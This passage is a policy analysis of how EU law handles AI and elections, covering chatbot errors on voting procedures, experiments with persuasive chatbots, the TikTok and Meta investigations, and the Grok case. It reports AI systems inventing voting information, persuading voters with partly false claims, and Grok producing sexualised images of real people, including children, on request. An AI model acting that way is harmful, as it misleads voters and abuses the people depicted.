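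Smaller chatbots with web search are still subject to the DSA's general duties for search engines, which the Commission and OpenAI have applied to ChatGPT since 2024. Providers of these smaller chatbots do not have to assess their effect on elections. The AI Act requires providers to tell people they are talking to an AI, but this does not prevent a chatbot from giving voters the wrong polling date.

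### How often chatbots get elections wrong

Democracy Reporting International has done the most sustained testing of chatbots in EU elections. For the 2024 European Parliament election, it questioned ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot in ten languages, each in the context of a different member state. Its *Access or Exit Democracy?* (2025) reviews this test and later ones.

The chatbots did worst on the voting process, where mistakes are easiest to prove. They regularly invented information about registration and voting procedures, and sometimes gave the wrong election date. Several told people in France that they could vote by post, which is not possible in European elections there. When someone asked in Turkish how to vote in the European election, one chatbot explained how to vote in Turkey's national elections. Even good answers often came with broken or irrelevant links.

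The chatbots were more careful with political advice. When asked "who should I vote for", they mostly declined to answer directly and gave general guidance or outlined the parties' positions, though a few answers came close to endorsing a party group.

The group repeated the exercise before the German federal election of February 2025 and found that the chatbots had improved somewhat. Misleading answers were much more common in German than in English, and the chatbots covered the positions of left-wing parties less fully than those of the centre-right and far right. The problem could be worse in smaller EU languages such as Maltese or Latvian, because companies have less reason to get them right than German, one of the EU's largest languages.

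The review gives no overall error rate, so it cannot show how often a typical voter would have received a wrong answer. The researchers also wrote the questions themselves. Real voters may word theirs differently, which the researchers found could change the quality of an answer, even from the same chatbot. The tests are good evidence that these errors happened, but weaker evidence of how many people they misled.

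Democracy Reporting International concluded that the safest course was for chatbots to refuse questions about the electoral process and send people to official sources. Google and Microsoft moved in this direction, and Gemini and Copilot refused more often in a follow-up study in June 2024. But before the German state elections that September, AlgorithmWatch and the research company CASM Technology found that the two chatbots did not refuse consistently, especially when tested through the developer interface. By October 2025, Democracy Reporting International found that newer versions of both were answering election questions again.

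Refusal has drawbacks too. A voter who gets no answer may turn to a less careful chatbot, and the models of late 2026 are much more capable than the ones in these tests. The group's longer-term proposal is more promising. Companies would work with election authorities so that chatbots take polling dates and rules directly from the official source.

### Voting advice and persuasion

A chatbot that gives accurate facts about the voting process can still advise voters unfairly. Shortly before the Dutch parliamentary election of October 2025, the Dutch data protection authority tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Mistral's chatbot as voting aids and compared their advice with that of the country's established voting aids. In 56% of cases the chatbots put either Geert Wilders's far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA first. One chatbot did so in more than 80% of cases. Some other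 parties almost never came first, even when the voter's views matched theirs.

A chatbot that reduces politics to one large party on each side takes votes from the other parties, even if nobody intended it to. In a parliament with more than a dozen parties, this could change who governs.

In December 2025 Hause Lin, David Rand and colleagues published experiments in Nature that tested deliberate persuasion by chatbots in the US election of 2024 and the Canadian and Polish elections of 2025. They randomly assigned people to talk with an AI model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. In the United States, the model that argued for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters towards her by 3.9 points on a 100-point scale, more than political advertisements typically achieve. In Canada and Poland, the models moved opposing voters by about 10 points. The models persuaded mainly with factual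 claims and evidence, some of it false, and in all three countries those that argued for the right-wing candidate made more inaccurate claims.

In a larger study published in Science the same month, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 models. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its persuasive effect by up to 51%, and instructing it how to argue increased the effect by up to 27%. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

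These experiments show what the technology can do once people agree to a conversation, but not how many voters would choose to talk to a campaign's chatbot, which is probably the main limit on its influence. ChatGPT is also not set up to argue for a candidate. The Dutch result is therefore a more direct warning about ordinary chatbots, because voters in that scenario ask for advice and the chatbot gives it.

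### Does the risk-assessment duty suit a chatbot?

The best argument for using the DSA is that Article 34 covers harm a service could cause through its design, whoever wrote the content. Verfassungsblog argued before the designation that leaving ChatGPT out would favour form over function. The AI Act's high-risk rules probably don't cover a general assistant, so they would not fill the gap.

The doubts come partly from people who wanted the designation. Lorente and Gardhouse ask whether a law built on protecting companies from liability for other people's content suits a system that produces its own, and whether the AI Act might be a better model. ChatGPT has no feed, followers or reposts, so the usual ways of reducing risk, such as recommending a post to fewer people, do not apply. Lorente and Gardhouse still consider its risks comparable to those of large platforms, because it can tailor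 its answers to each person and people cannot easily see how it arrives at them.

Slaughter and May point out that AI systems change quickly through model updates and new features. A risk assessment written in January may describe a model that OpenAI has replaced by the summer, and the DSA requires a new assessment only for changes likely to have a critical impact. Enforcement would probably be as slow as in other DSA cases. Verfassungsblog also cites estimates that compliance costs a large platform between $150 million and €260 million a year. A company of OpenAI's size can afford this, but it would be a serious burden for a European competitor that reached the threshold.

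How companies measure risk is a bigger problem than any of these. Several companies judge a harm's severity by how many people it reaches. If OpenAI does the same, it could rate the risk as low, because each wrong answer reaches one person. But if one in a hundred of ChatGPT search's 185.6 million monthly users in the EU asked how to vote, and one answer in twenty was wrong, about 93,000 people would have false information, and there would be no post for anyone to report.

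The DSA allows companies to count this way. Before each national election, OpenAI could test ChatGPT in every EU language on questions about the voting process and publish the error rates. The Commission could compare the results with those of Bing and Google.

The duty is much less suited to advice on whom to vote for, because there is no official answer to compare it with, though a test like the Dutch one can show when a chatbot keeps recommending the same parties. OpenAI might also argue that such advice belongs to the chat function and leave it out of its first assessment. The Commission would then have to decide whether chat is a related system, and OpenAI could challenge that decision in the EU courts.

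## The investigations into TikTok and Meta over elections

The Commission was investigating how social networks handle elections before ChatGPT had a search feature. The companies involved are X, TikTok and Meta. The Commission has not yet issued a finding on elections against TikTok or Meta. The TikTok case grew out of Romania's 2024 presidential election, whose first round the country's Constitutional Court annulled.

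### From the first round to the annulment

About 9.4 million Romanians voted in the first round on 24 November 2024, a turnout of 52.55%, according to the blog EU Law Radar. Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent whom most polls had put in single figures, came first with almost 23% of the vote. He had campaigned mainly on TikTok and declared that he had spent nothing. Elena Lasconi, a centre-right mayor, qualified with him for the run-off on 8 December.

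Four days after the vote, Romania's Supreme Council of National Defence, chaired by President Klaus Iohannis, accused TikTok of favouring one candidate by not marking his videos as election material. TikTok denied treating Georgescu differently from his rivals. The Constitutional Court ordered a recount and confirmed the result on 2 December.

On 4 December Iohannis declassified reports from the intelligence services and the interior ministry. The domestic intelligence service wrote that about 25,000 TikTok accounts linked to Georgescu's campaign had become very active in the two weeks before the vote. Nearly 800 of them dated from 2016 but had hardly posted before those two weeks. Influencers had taken money to make videos about the qualities of a good president, and one TikTok user had paid $381,000 in a month to accounts that promoted Georgescu. The domestic service thought the influencer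 campaign resembled a Russian operation in Ukraine, and the foreign intelligence service described Romania as a target of aggressive Russian action. Neither service published proof that Moscow had directed the campaign.

On 6 December the Constitutional Court annulled the whole election, after Romanians abroad had begun voting in the run-off. The decision was unanimous and rested partly on the declassified findings, as Albert noted in *TikTok and the Romanian elections* (2024). The electoral authorities barred Georgescu from the rerun in May 2025, and Nicușor Dan, the mayor of Bucharest, won it.

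### The Venice Commission on annulling a vote

The Venice Commission advises the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, on constitutional law. In January 2025 it published an urgent report on when a constitutional court may cancel an election, without judging whether the Romanian court had been right. It wrote that cancellation must remain a last resort, for cases where irregularities may have affected the outcome, and that a court should base its reasons on clearly established facts. It said classified intelligence can provide context but should not be the only basis for a decision, because outsiders cannot check it. The commission accepted that breaches of the law through online campaigning are particularly hard to prove.

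The Romanian ruling does badly by this standard. The judges relied heavily on reports that had been secret until two days earlier, and they did not explain how far the TikTok campaign could have changed the result. Defenders of the ruling can reply that nobody could have produced a reliable estimate within two weeks, and that a run-off would have been much harder to undo than a first round. Those are reasons why the court had to act quickly, but they don't make the published evidence any stronger.

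### Who paid for the campaign

Georgescu reported no spending, but paid influencer videos had helped his candidacy. On 20 December 2024 the Romanian investigative outlet Snoop reported that the tax authority had traced the videos to the National Liberal Party, which was then in government and had its own candidate in the race. The party had hired an agency, which recruited influencers through an online marketplace. The influencers followed a script that described an ideal president without naming anyone, and many comments under their videos named Georgescu. The party confirmed that it had hired the agency but said that others had hijacked its campaign.

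This weakened one of the most striking examples in the declassified reports, the influencer campaign that the domestic service had compared to a Russian operation. But it did not explain why old accounts suddenly became active or who wrote the comments. A hostile state or Georgescu's own supporters could have exploited the campaign, even though a Romanian party had paid for it.

Prosecutors also detained the TikTok user behind the $381,000, a businessman named Bogdan Peșchir, in March 2025 on suspicion of corrupting voters. His payments matter for the case against TikTok because, unlike the Liberals' contract with an agency, they went through the platform, where TikTok could have seen them.

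### Little sign of generative AI

Generative AI played little visible part in any of this. The Constitutional Court wrote that the campaign had used digital technologies and artificial intelligence without transparency and in breach of electoral law, but it did not identify any synthetic video or recording. The judges may have meant TikTok's recommender system, which is a form of AI but does not generate content.

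In the campaign that the intelligence services described, real influencers read from a script, and existing accounts liked, shared and commented. None of this needed generative AI. The AI Act's duty to label did not yet apply, and labels would have made no difference to videos of real people. The relevant rules were those on hidden payments and fake accounts.

A language model may have written some of the comments, but nobody has published a count. Language models could make a similar campaign harder to stop, because accounts that each write in their own style are harder to connect than hundreds that post the same name under the same videos. The Romanian case therefore matters for AI and elections as a test of whether the DSA can deal with coordinated accounts before they become more convincing.

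### What the Commission is examining

The Commission acted quickly at first. On 5 December 2024, the day before the annulment, it ordered TikTok to preserve data on risks to elections and civic discourse. It opened formal proceedings on 17 December, 23 days after the first round. The European Commission's *Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on election risks* (2024) describes two areas of investigation:

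- TikTok's recommender systems, and in particular the risk that coordinated fake accounts or automated tools could manipulate them
- TikTok's policies on political advertisements and on political content that someone has paid for

In both areas, the Commission is also asking whether TikTok took enough account of regional and linguistic differences between national elections. If the Commission confirms its suspicions, TikTok will have breached its duties to assess and to reduce systemic risks.

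The second area is how well TikTok enforced its own rules on influencers. The platform does not accept political advertisements and forbids creators to take money for political posts. An influencer who reads a paid script without naming a candidate is a hard case, because a moderator who saw only the video could not have known that a party had paid for it.

The Commission based its suspicions on the declassified reports, third-party reports, TikTok's 2023 and 2024 risk assessments, its replies to requests for information, and internal company documents. Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán is assisting the Commission.

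Commission President Ursula von der Leyen spoke of "serious indications that foreign actors interfered" through TikTok. Press reports, such as Fortune's *EU says it has ‘serious indications’ Russia used TikTok* (2024), linked this to Russia, which the Commission's announcement did not name. It hardly matters to the DSA case who was behind the accounts, because a platform has to guard against manipulation whether it comes from a foreign intelligence service, a domestic party or a fan club.

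The order to preserve data covered national elections between 24 November 2024 and 31 March 2025, including the German federal election in February 2025 but not the Romanian rerun in May. The rerun would have made a useful comparison, since TikTok had had five months to improve its protection of Romanian voters.

### What TikTok says it removed

In an April 2025 report under the Code of Conduct on Disinformation, TikTok described its response to the Romanian election. It had removed over 5,500 election-related items for breaking its rules since late October 2024 (Hodea, *TikTok riscă o amendă de până la 6% din cifra de afaceri*, 2026) and taken down six covert influence networks that targeted Romanian audiences in 2024 (DailyBusiness.ro, *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România*, 2026).

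These figures show that TikTok took action. But the count of networks covers the whole year, so it does not show how many of the six were still active in the last two weeks of the campaign, when the accounts in the intelligence reports became active. The count of removed items does not show how many people had watched them. Neither figure covers the recommender system, which could have promoted Georgescu's videos even if none of them broke a rule.

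### The state of the case

The investigation was still open on 8 October 2026, when the Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier spoke about it in Brussels. He said the Commission had needed to check the Romanian allegations before opening a case. It now had a framework for working with TikTok and was asking the company for a large amount of evidence. Other European elections could provide more evidence of how TikTok behaves during campaigns. Regnier stressed that the Commission was not trying to decide who should win an election.

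Evidence from other countries could considerably strengthen the Commission's case. TikTok can present failures in one election as isolated, but the same weakness in Romania, Germany and elsewhere would point to a problem with how the service works. However, Europe holds several national elections a year, so the Commission could always wait for more evidence.

Albert saw the case from the start as combining slow analysis of systemic risks with a hurried response to a political crisis. The Commission opened it in a hurry and has worked on it slowly ever since.

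### TikTok's other cases

While the election case stayed open, the Commission issued three sets of preliminary findings against TikTok on other subjects in 2026.

| Subject | Preliminary findings | What the Commission objects to or suspects |
|---|---|---|
| Addictive design | 6 February 2026 | Infinite scroll, autoplay and a highly personalised feed |
| Minors | July 2026 | Weak protection of children's accounts |
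| "Rabbit holes" | 6 November 2026 | A feed that keeps recommending similar videos, including harmful ones |
| Elections | None so far | Manipulation of the recommender system; paid political content |

In February, the Commission found that infinite scroll could put people into "autopilot mode", according to Stokel-Walker's *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (2026). TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless". Its parent company, ByteDance, reportedly hoped for revenue of up to $186 billion in 2025, and a fine of 6% of that would be about $11 billion. The July findings included a setting on children's accounts, according to Capital's *Conturile copiilor de pe TikTok, sub lupa Bruxellesului*.

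The November findings are the closest to the election case because they also concern the recommender system. TikTok's "For You" feed recommends more of whatever kind of video someone interacts with, and in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the European Commission describes how this can harm people when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. The Commission preliminarily found fault with both TikTok's assessment of the risk and its measures against it. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, points out that this reasoning has implications for other very large platforms with similar feeds.

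If the Commission confirms these findings, they could also help with elections, because they would establish that a company can break the law by not examining what its recommender system does, even when each video is lawful. Many misleading clips of candidates are lawful.

### Why an election case is harder to prove

The election case isn't unusually slow by the Commission's standards. The Commission opened the investigation into addictive design in February 2024 and took almost two years to reach its findings, and the election case has now been open for about as long. The findings on rabbit holes took almost 33 months. At that pace, the election case would produce preliminary findings in September 2027, some months after France's next presidential election.

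But the election case also seems harder. An investigator can open the app on any day and watch how infinite scroll works, whereas the feeds that Romanians saw in November 2024 are gone, and each person's was different. The Commission has to reconstruct them from records that TikTok holds, and the company has probably changed its recommender system many times since.

The Commission must also distinguish manipulation from genuine popularity. Georgescu had real supporters, and a recommender system that promotes videos people like is working as TikTok intended. Fake accounts may have started his rise, added a little to it or made almost no difference. Infinite scroll can keep a teenager awake without any outside attack, but in Romania TikTok can argue that outsiders deceived it and that it removed the networks it found. This is not a full defence, because Article 34 expressly covers deliberate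 manipulation, but it shifts the question to how many hidden accounts a diligent platform may miss, which the DSA does not specify.

Secret evidence is another difficulty. TikTok can read the European Commission's file, so an allegation based on an intelligence source that cannot be named would be hard to defend in court. The Venice Commission warned constitutional judges about classified material, and the same problem applies here.

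The Commission has an easier task than the Romanian judges in one respect. It has to show that TikTok did not properly assess a foreseeable risk or did not take reasonable measures against it, but it does not have to show that the campaign changed the result or even a single vote.

The Commission's suspicion about language and region may be its most useful, because it could check whether TikTok had enough moderators who read Romanian, and whether TikTok's 2023 and 2024 risk assessments considered Romania at all, without proving who ran each account. The Commission seems to have used similar evidence on rabbit holes. TikTok had named some of the problems in its own risk assessments, but the Commission objected that it had not analysed them properly, as Martin reported in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (2026).

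### The case against Meta

The Commission opened proceedings against Meta on 30 April 2024, five weeks before the European Parliament election. Von der Leyen presented the case as a defence against disinformation and manipulation by third countries, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission opens formal proceedings against Facebook and Instagram*. It covered four areas, three of which are relevant to elections:

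- deceptive advertisements and disinformation campaigns on Facebook and Instagram
- Meta's policy of showing people less political content, which the Law Society of Ireland's *EU probes Meta’s political-content policies* (2024) also described
- the lack of an effective tool that outsiders could use to monitor the election in real time, as Eunews (2024) reported

The fourth area was the way people report illegal content.

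The Commission's second suspicion is that Meta made political posts too hard to find, whereas it suspects TikTok of letting a candidate's videos spread too easily. Both can affect an election, but together the two suspicions give platforms little guidance on how much political content their recommender systems should show. In January 2025, Meta announced that it would recommend more political content again.

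The third suspicion arose because Meta was about to close CrowdTangle, a tool that showed journalists and researchers which posts were spreading fastest. Meta closed it in August 2024 and offered approved researchers a replacement that most newsrooms cannot use. Tools like CrowdTangle help fact-checkers find deepfakes while they are still spreading.

The parts of the case that have moved forward have little to do with elections. The commitments that became binding on 30 November 2026 concern reporting and appeals. Reporting illegal content on Facebook or Instagram used to take between 11 and 20 clicks, and Meta must now make the reporting tool accessible within two, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). This could help a candidate report an illegal deepfake. The Commission also closed two other lines of inquiry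 after concluding that the conditions for continuing them were not met.

The findings of 3 December 2026 on scam advertisements came from the first area, deceptive advertising. The European Commission wrote that Meta's users in the EU had seen millions of these advertisements billions of times. Meta had identified the risk, which remained largely unchanged over its first four yearly assessments. The Commission criticised Meta for inadequately examining tactics such as AI impersonation and for not detecting fake accounts that post scams in bulk.

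Scams are probably easier to prove than election manipulation because victims lose money and complain, which voters who believe a false advertisement rarely do. For scams, the Commission could draw on complaints received through the Irish, Czech and Austrian coordinators.

The Commission has proposed that Meta have effective ways of knowing who is behind each advertisement, for example by verifying advertisers, which would also be useful in elections. Meta stopped accepting political advertisements in the EU in October 2025, but the Romanian civic group Funky Citizens later found 437 advertisements with political content on Romanian Facebook pages, of which only 21 had a political label, according to EU DisinfoLab's *Disinfo Update* (2026). The group may have counted some advertisements that Meta would not call political, but if Meta had to verify its advertisers, it would at least know who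 had paid for them.

The Commission is still investigating disinformation, the visibility of political content and the monitoring tool. More than two and a half years after the case opened, it has published no preliminary findings on any of them.

### The Commission's staff

The delay is partly due to how few people do this work. *EU Commission ramping up digital platform enforcement* (Kroet, 2025) reported that the Commission's DSA unit had about 81 staff in 2024 and was looking for 60 more in April 2025. By then it had 127 people on the DSA and wanted 200 by the end of the year, according to CADE's *EU plans major staff boost for digital rules*. Both articles reported that none of the investigations had ended, but the Commission had closed the TikTok Lite case in August 2024.

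According to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026), the Commission recruited 80 people in 2025, 26 of them for its offices in the member states, but they arrived later than planned. The equivalent of about 138 full-time staff worked that year on the supervision funded by the companies' fees, which was fewer than six for each of the 24 services designated by the end of the year. Two thirds of these staff were contract agents. A few more people worked on other DSA tasks.

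In 2025 Commission staff sent more than 80 requests for information, issued seven sets of preliminary findings and prepared the first fine, against X. By the end of that year the Commission had opened 19 formal proceedings. It also paid for outside expertise on subjects including recommender systems, financial scams and the protection of minors. Elections are not among the subjects it named, though the list is incomplete. The list does match the order in which results have arrived.

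The Commission has since taken on more work by designating more services, including ChatGPT, and opening a case against Booking.com in October 2026. In November, EU DisinfoLab still described the Commission's enforcement of the DSA as understaffed.

More staff would not solve every enforcement problem. In *Europe's Digital Rules Need an Independent Enforcer*, Zenner and Koomen (2026) counted 171 EU digital laws and 315 bodies that enforce them. TikTok's recommender system alone falls under the DSA, the AI Act, and the EU's data protection and audiovisual laws, which have different regulators and conflicting deadlines. They also see a conflict between the Commission's job of policing companies and its efforts to court the governments of those companies' home countries.

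The think tank Bruegel made a similar argument in *The case for a European Union digital enforcement authority* (2026). It wrote that the Commission was under pressure to relax enforcement to avoid retaliation from the United States. It warned that the Commission might give in, or resist so hard that it punished foreign companies unfairly. Bruegel proposed giving some of the Commission's powers to an independent agency.

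An independent agency would be especially useful in election cases. Many people would see a fine on TikTok over Romania as a judgment on the annulment of the country's presidential election, and the Commission is a political body whose president spoke of foreign interference on the day the case opened. But an agency would have the same problems with missing feeds and secret evidence, and the EU would first have to pass a law to create it.

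## X, Grok and generated images of real people

The Commission's cases against TikTok and Meta mostly concern content that other people post or pay to promote. X also produces content itself through its chatbot Grok, which can generate and alter pictures, including pictures of real people. The Commission has been investigating X since December 2023 and opened a separate case over Grok in January 2026.

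### The fine of December 2025

The 2023 proceedings, the first under the DSA, covered X's handling of illegal content and its defences against manipulation, including Community Notes. They also covered the paid blue checkmark, the advertising archive and researchers' access to public data. On 5 December 2025 the Commission found breaches in the last three areas and fined X €120 million. A blog post, *European Commission hits Elon Musk's microblog X with 120 million Euro fine* (2025), gives the amount for each breach.

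| Breach | Share of the fine | Why it matters in an election |
|---|---|---|
| Blue checkmark | €45 million | A fake candidate account can buy a badge that looks like proof of identity |
| Researchers' access to data | €40 million | Outsiders struggle to trace fake accounts or follow how a deepfake spread |
| Advertising archive | €35 million | Outsiders struggle to check who paid for a message |

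When X was called Twitter, it gave the checkmark to well-known people whose identity it had verified. X now sells it to anyone who subscribes. The Commission concluded that this deceives users and exposes them to scams, including impersonation fraud (Pingen, 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*).

The Commission's questions about illegal content and manipulation, which are the most relevant to elections, have been open for almost three years. In January 2025, weeks before the German federal election, the Commission ordered X to keep internal documents about changes to its recommender system until the end of that year. The three breaches for which it fined X were easier to prove, since an investigator can buy a checkmark or search X's ad archive and see what happens.

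### What X has to change

X had 60 working days to tell the Commission what it would do about the checkmark, and 90 to deal with the archive and data access, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. *EU Proceedings Against X*, from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, cites media reports that X submitted proposals on the checkmark on time.

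In July 2026 the Commission accepted an action plan for the other two breaches. Under the plan, X will improve the archive's search functions and publish more about each advertisement. It will also give eligible researchers free access to public data and stop forbidding them to collect it automatically from the site (scraping). The European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) also reports that the European Board for Digital Services had judged the plan insufficient because of the way X proposed to audit the changes. The Commission accepted the plan after clarifying several points that X must take into account.

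X has until about mid-January 2027 to carry out the plan, and an external audit will follow. If researchers get the data, they could use it during the French presidential campaign. The Board's objection suggests that an auditor might confirm that an application process exists even if researchers still wait months for an answer.

### The court challenge

In February 2026 Elon Musk, X and xAI Holdings each appealed to the EU's General Court, according to Agence Europe's *X challenges €120 million fine imposed on it under DSA*. In a statement quoted by the security company Bitdefender, X complained of an "incomplete and superficial investigation" and of breaches of its rights of defence. An appeal does not automatically suspend a Commission decision, so X has to comply while it contests the fine.

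X's case is the first challenge to a DSA enforcement decision to reach the court, according to the US Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026). The department announced in September that the US government had applied to support X in the case, which was then still pending. The Commission's spokesman said the Commission had plenty of evidence and was ready to defend its position (Cook and Chan, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, 2026).

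One disputed point could affect later cases, including the one over Grok. The Commission held Musk and his companies jointly liable as the "provider" of X and based the fine on the turnover of the whole group he controls. The US government objects that this reaches a private individual and companies with no connection to X. If the court agrees, X's maximum fine over Grok might fall considerably, because the 6% limit would apply to a smaller turnover. Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán also believes Musk has "decisive influence" over X, according to The Irish Times' *Irish media regulator believes Elon Musk has ‘decisive influence’ over X* (2026), which covered his attempt to stop a separate Irish investigation into X's complaints system.

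### What X owed the Commission before it launched Grok's image functions

xAI, another of Musk's companies, develops Grok. X has built it into the platform in several ways since 2024, according to *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026) by SCL, a British association for technology law. Users can generate text and images with Grok, which can also add context to posts.

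In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could get Grok to alter a photo of a real person by giving it a short instruction. People used this to undress women and children in photos. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites an estimate from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that Grok produced at least 23,000 sexualised images of children.

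X had to assess the function before launch if it was likely to have a critical impact on the risks X poses. X should have worked out how people might abuse it, tested it and decided on safeguards, such as refusing certain instructions. The Commission is examining whether X did this and sent the Commission a report before launch.

X could argue that it added Grok in small steps, none of them critical. That may be plausible for a chatbot that answers questions about posts, but much less so for a function that alters a stranger's photo on request, because a harasser previously needed a separate tool and had to upload the result to X.

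Vergnolle, a legal scholar, found that none of X's three yearly assessments mentioned Grok as a possible risk. In one of them, X called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but rated its own controls "managed" and the risk low. Vergnolle studied the legal and technical links between X and Grok and concluded that Grok is either part of X's service or a "related system". In both cases X should have assessed it. The Commission's reading of "related system" in Article 34 may also determine how much of its ChatGPT service OpenAI has to assess.

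### The Commission's case over Grok

The European Commission opened the case on 26 January 2026. According to its *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), it is examining how X assessed and reduced the risks from Grok's functions, in particular illegal content, gender-based violence and serious harm to people's well-being. The Commission did not list elections among these risks, which it said "seem to have materialised".

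On the same day, the Commission extended the 2023 proceedings to X's recommender system, including its switch to one based on Grok, PPC Land reported. The switch means that an AI model from Musk's own company helps select the posts people see. This part of the case concerns systemic risks in general, so it can cover elections. A small bias in the model towards one candidate's posts could affect millions of feeds without any user noticing, and it would be hard to distinguish from users' own preferences. Nobody has shown that Grok has such a bias. The record of changes proposed in the draft election guidelines would make it easier to check for one.

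In February 2026 Prabhat Agarwal, the Commission's director for online platforms, said generative AI was a key issue for that year's enforcement (Brandstätter, 2026, *GenAI, design features are key for 2026 DSA enforcement, commission official says*). By early December the Commission had not reached a decision on Grok.

Vergnolle treats the case as a test of the whole system. She doubts that the Commission will manage to act against disinformation if it can't act effectively against child abuse images, which hardly anyone disputes are illegal. Ten months is short compared with the TikTok and Meta cases, so it is early to call this a failure. But whether X sent the Commission a report before launching the function should be among the simplest questions in any DSA case, because answering it doesn't require judging any image.

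### One company owns the generator and the platform

The Grok function that can undress a person in a photo can also produce a picture of an election candidate in handcuffs or shaking hands with a dictator, unless Grok blocks the request.

Facebook could say that it had not made the tool behind the fake Connolly bulletin, but X cannot say the same about a picture made with Grok. A user can request a picture of a candidate on X and publish it there within minutes, perhaps in reply to the candidate's own post. X and xAI could refuse the request, mark the picture, recognise the mark when someone uploads a copy, and limit how far the recommender system spreads it. The 2024 election guidelines recommend such steps. The AI Act's marking duty now covers Grok too, although xAI had not signed the Code of Practice by mid-November.

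Joint ownership of X and Grok could make the platform safer if the owner chose to add safeguards, because no other company would have to cooperate. Vergnolle cites reports that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, and she thinks the company left out safeguards for the sake of speed and edginess. xAI could make Grok refuse every picture of a politician, but this would also block harmless satire. A narrower rule would still allow cartoons. For example, in the weeks before a vote, Grok could refuse to make realistic images of events that never happened.

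### Sexualised deepfakes of members of the European Parliament

The German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation has tried to measure how far sexualised deepfakes affect politicians. For *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) used Google's search tools between 26 and 30 September to look for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament (MEPs) on 200 websites known for deepfake pornography, leaked pictures of celebrities or intimate photos taken without consent. They found 50 MEPs "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography, and these MEPs came from groups across the political spectrum. Forty-six of them were women. That is about one in six of the women in the Parliament, compared with about one in 110 of the men.

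The phrase "associated with" covers very different situations, and some MEPs fall into more than one category.

| What the search found | MEPs |
|---|---|
| Manipulated sexual imagery online at the time | 8 |
| A "gateway" page with the MEP's biography or portrait and a link to an AI tool for undressing people | 22 |
| A named page, source photos or a request for such images in a forum | 11 |
| A search result whose content was no longer findable, or may never have existed | 37 |
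| A search result from a website that authorities had shut down | 26 |

The audit confirmed live imagery of eight MEPs, all of them women. The figure of 50 should not be read as 50 people with deepfakes online, because some websites put politicians' names on empty pages to attract visitors from search engines. The method misses anything Google had not indexed, and the 200 websites did not include private chats or large social networks. The audit therefore does not show how many MEPs Grok users have digitally undressed. The researchers did not download any of the imagery, for good ethical reasons, so they relied on what the search returned.

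The gateway pages may be the most worrying result because they show a politician's picture alongside a way to digitally undress her, so visitors can create new images at any time.

These images can influence an election even if no voter believes them, because they can drive women out of politics. Shultz and colleagues cite research by HateAid, a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse, in which 22% of women in politics affected by digital violence had considered giving up political work completely. The figure doesn't measure how many left, and digital violence includes much more than deepfakes. Still, it suggests a harm that platforms' risk assessments could easily miss if they look only at what voters are told, since moderators can't find a woman's decision not to stand by reviewing posts.

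### Small websites and the limits of the DSA

The duty to assess systemic risks does not apply to the websites in the audit, which Shultz and colleagues describe as small and often outside the EU. The sites have to act only when someone reports an illegal item, so the victim has to find the image first. EU data protection law already forbids this use of a person's picture, but the operators are often anonymous or beyond the reach of EU authorities. Neither law sets a fixed deadline for removal, whereas the US and UK now require platforms to remove such images within 48 hours.

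The DSA could do more about Google Search, which is a very large service. Authorities seized the deepfake website CFAKE in June 2026, but more than three months later a Google search still returned its pages for ten MEPs. The researchers want search engines to automatically remove all results for a website once authorities have seized it. This modest request would not require Google to judge any picture.

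### The ban on "nudification" apps

Since 2 December 2026 the AI Act has banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) explains that the ban covers selling such a system in the EU, putting it into service and using it. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, compared with 6% under the DSA.

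General image generators must also comply with the EU ban on AI nudification apps. Their providers need adequate safeguards, such as safe prompt design or abuse detection (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). The ban therefore probably applies to Grok if it still undresses people on request.

A sexual deepfake remains prohibited under this rule even if it is clearly labelled, whereas a professional who publishes another kind of deepfake of a candidate can comply with Article 50 by disclosing that it is a deepfake. The word "realistic" probably excludes drawn caricatures, which have a long history in politics.

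The ban's effect on private individuals is less clear. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, writes that it covers anyone who uses an app for this purpose. But the AI Act exempts purely personal use from the duties of deployers, so a person who uses an app at home to make a fake nude image of a local councillor may be liable only under national criminal law. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines about the ban until 8 January 2027.

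National authorities and the AI Office enforce the ban, and victims can complain to them or go to court. On the day the ban took effect, the Commission also used the DSA to ask Google Play, the Apple App Store, Google Search and Meta how they keep nudification apps from spreading, according to its *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. The Commission did not ask X, though it was already investigating the platform over Grok.

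### New rules or better enforcement

Vergnolle, who criticizes the ban without defending the apps, asks whether Europe should add new provisions when it could enforce the existing ones vigorously. Her case is strong for Grok, because X was already a very large service and the DSA required it to assess the risks before launching the function. A ban in 2024 would have given the Commission a second law to enforce against the same company.

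The argument is weaker for the small websites, because the DSA's strictest duties never applied to them. Shultz and colleagues want better enforcement of data protection law, but also new duties for the businesses these websites depend on, including payment companies, web hosts and domain registrars. A payment company in the EU is much easier to find than the owner of an anonymous website. The new ban also helps indirectly, because it makes the apps illegal throughout the EU, so app stores can no longer treat carrying them as a matter of taste or of their own terms.

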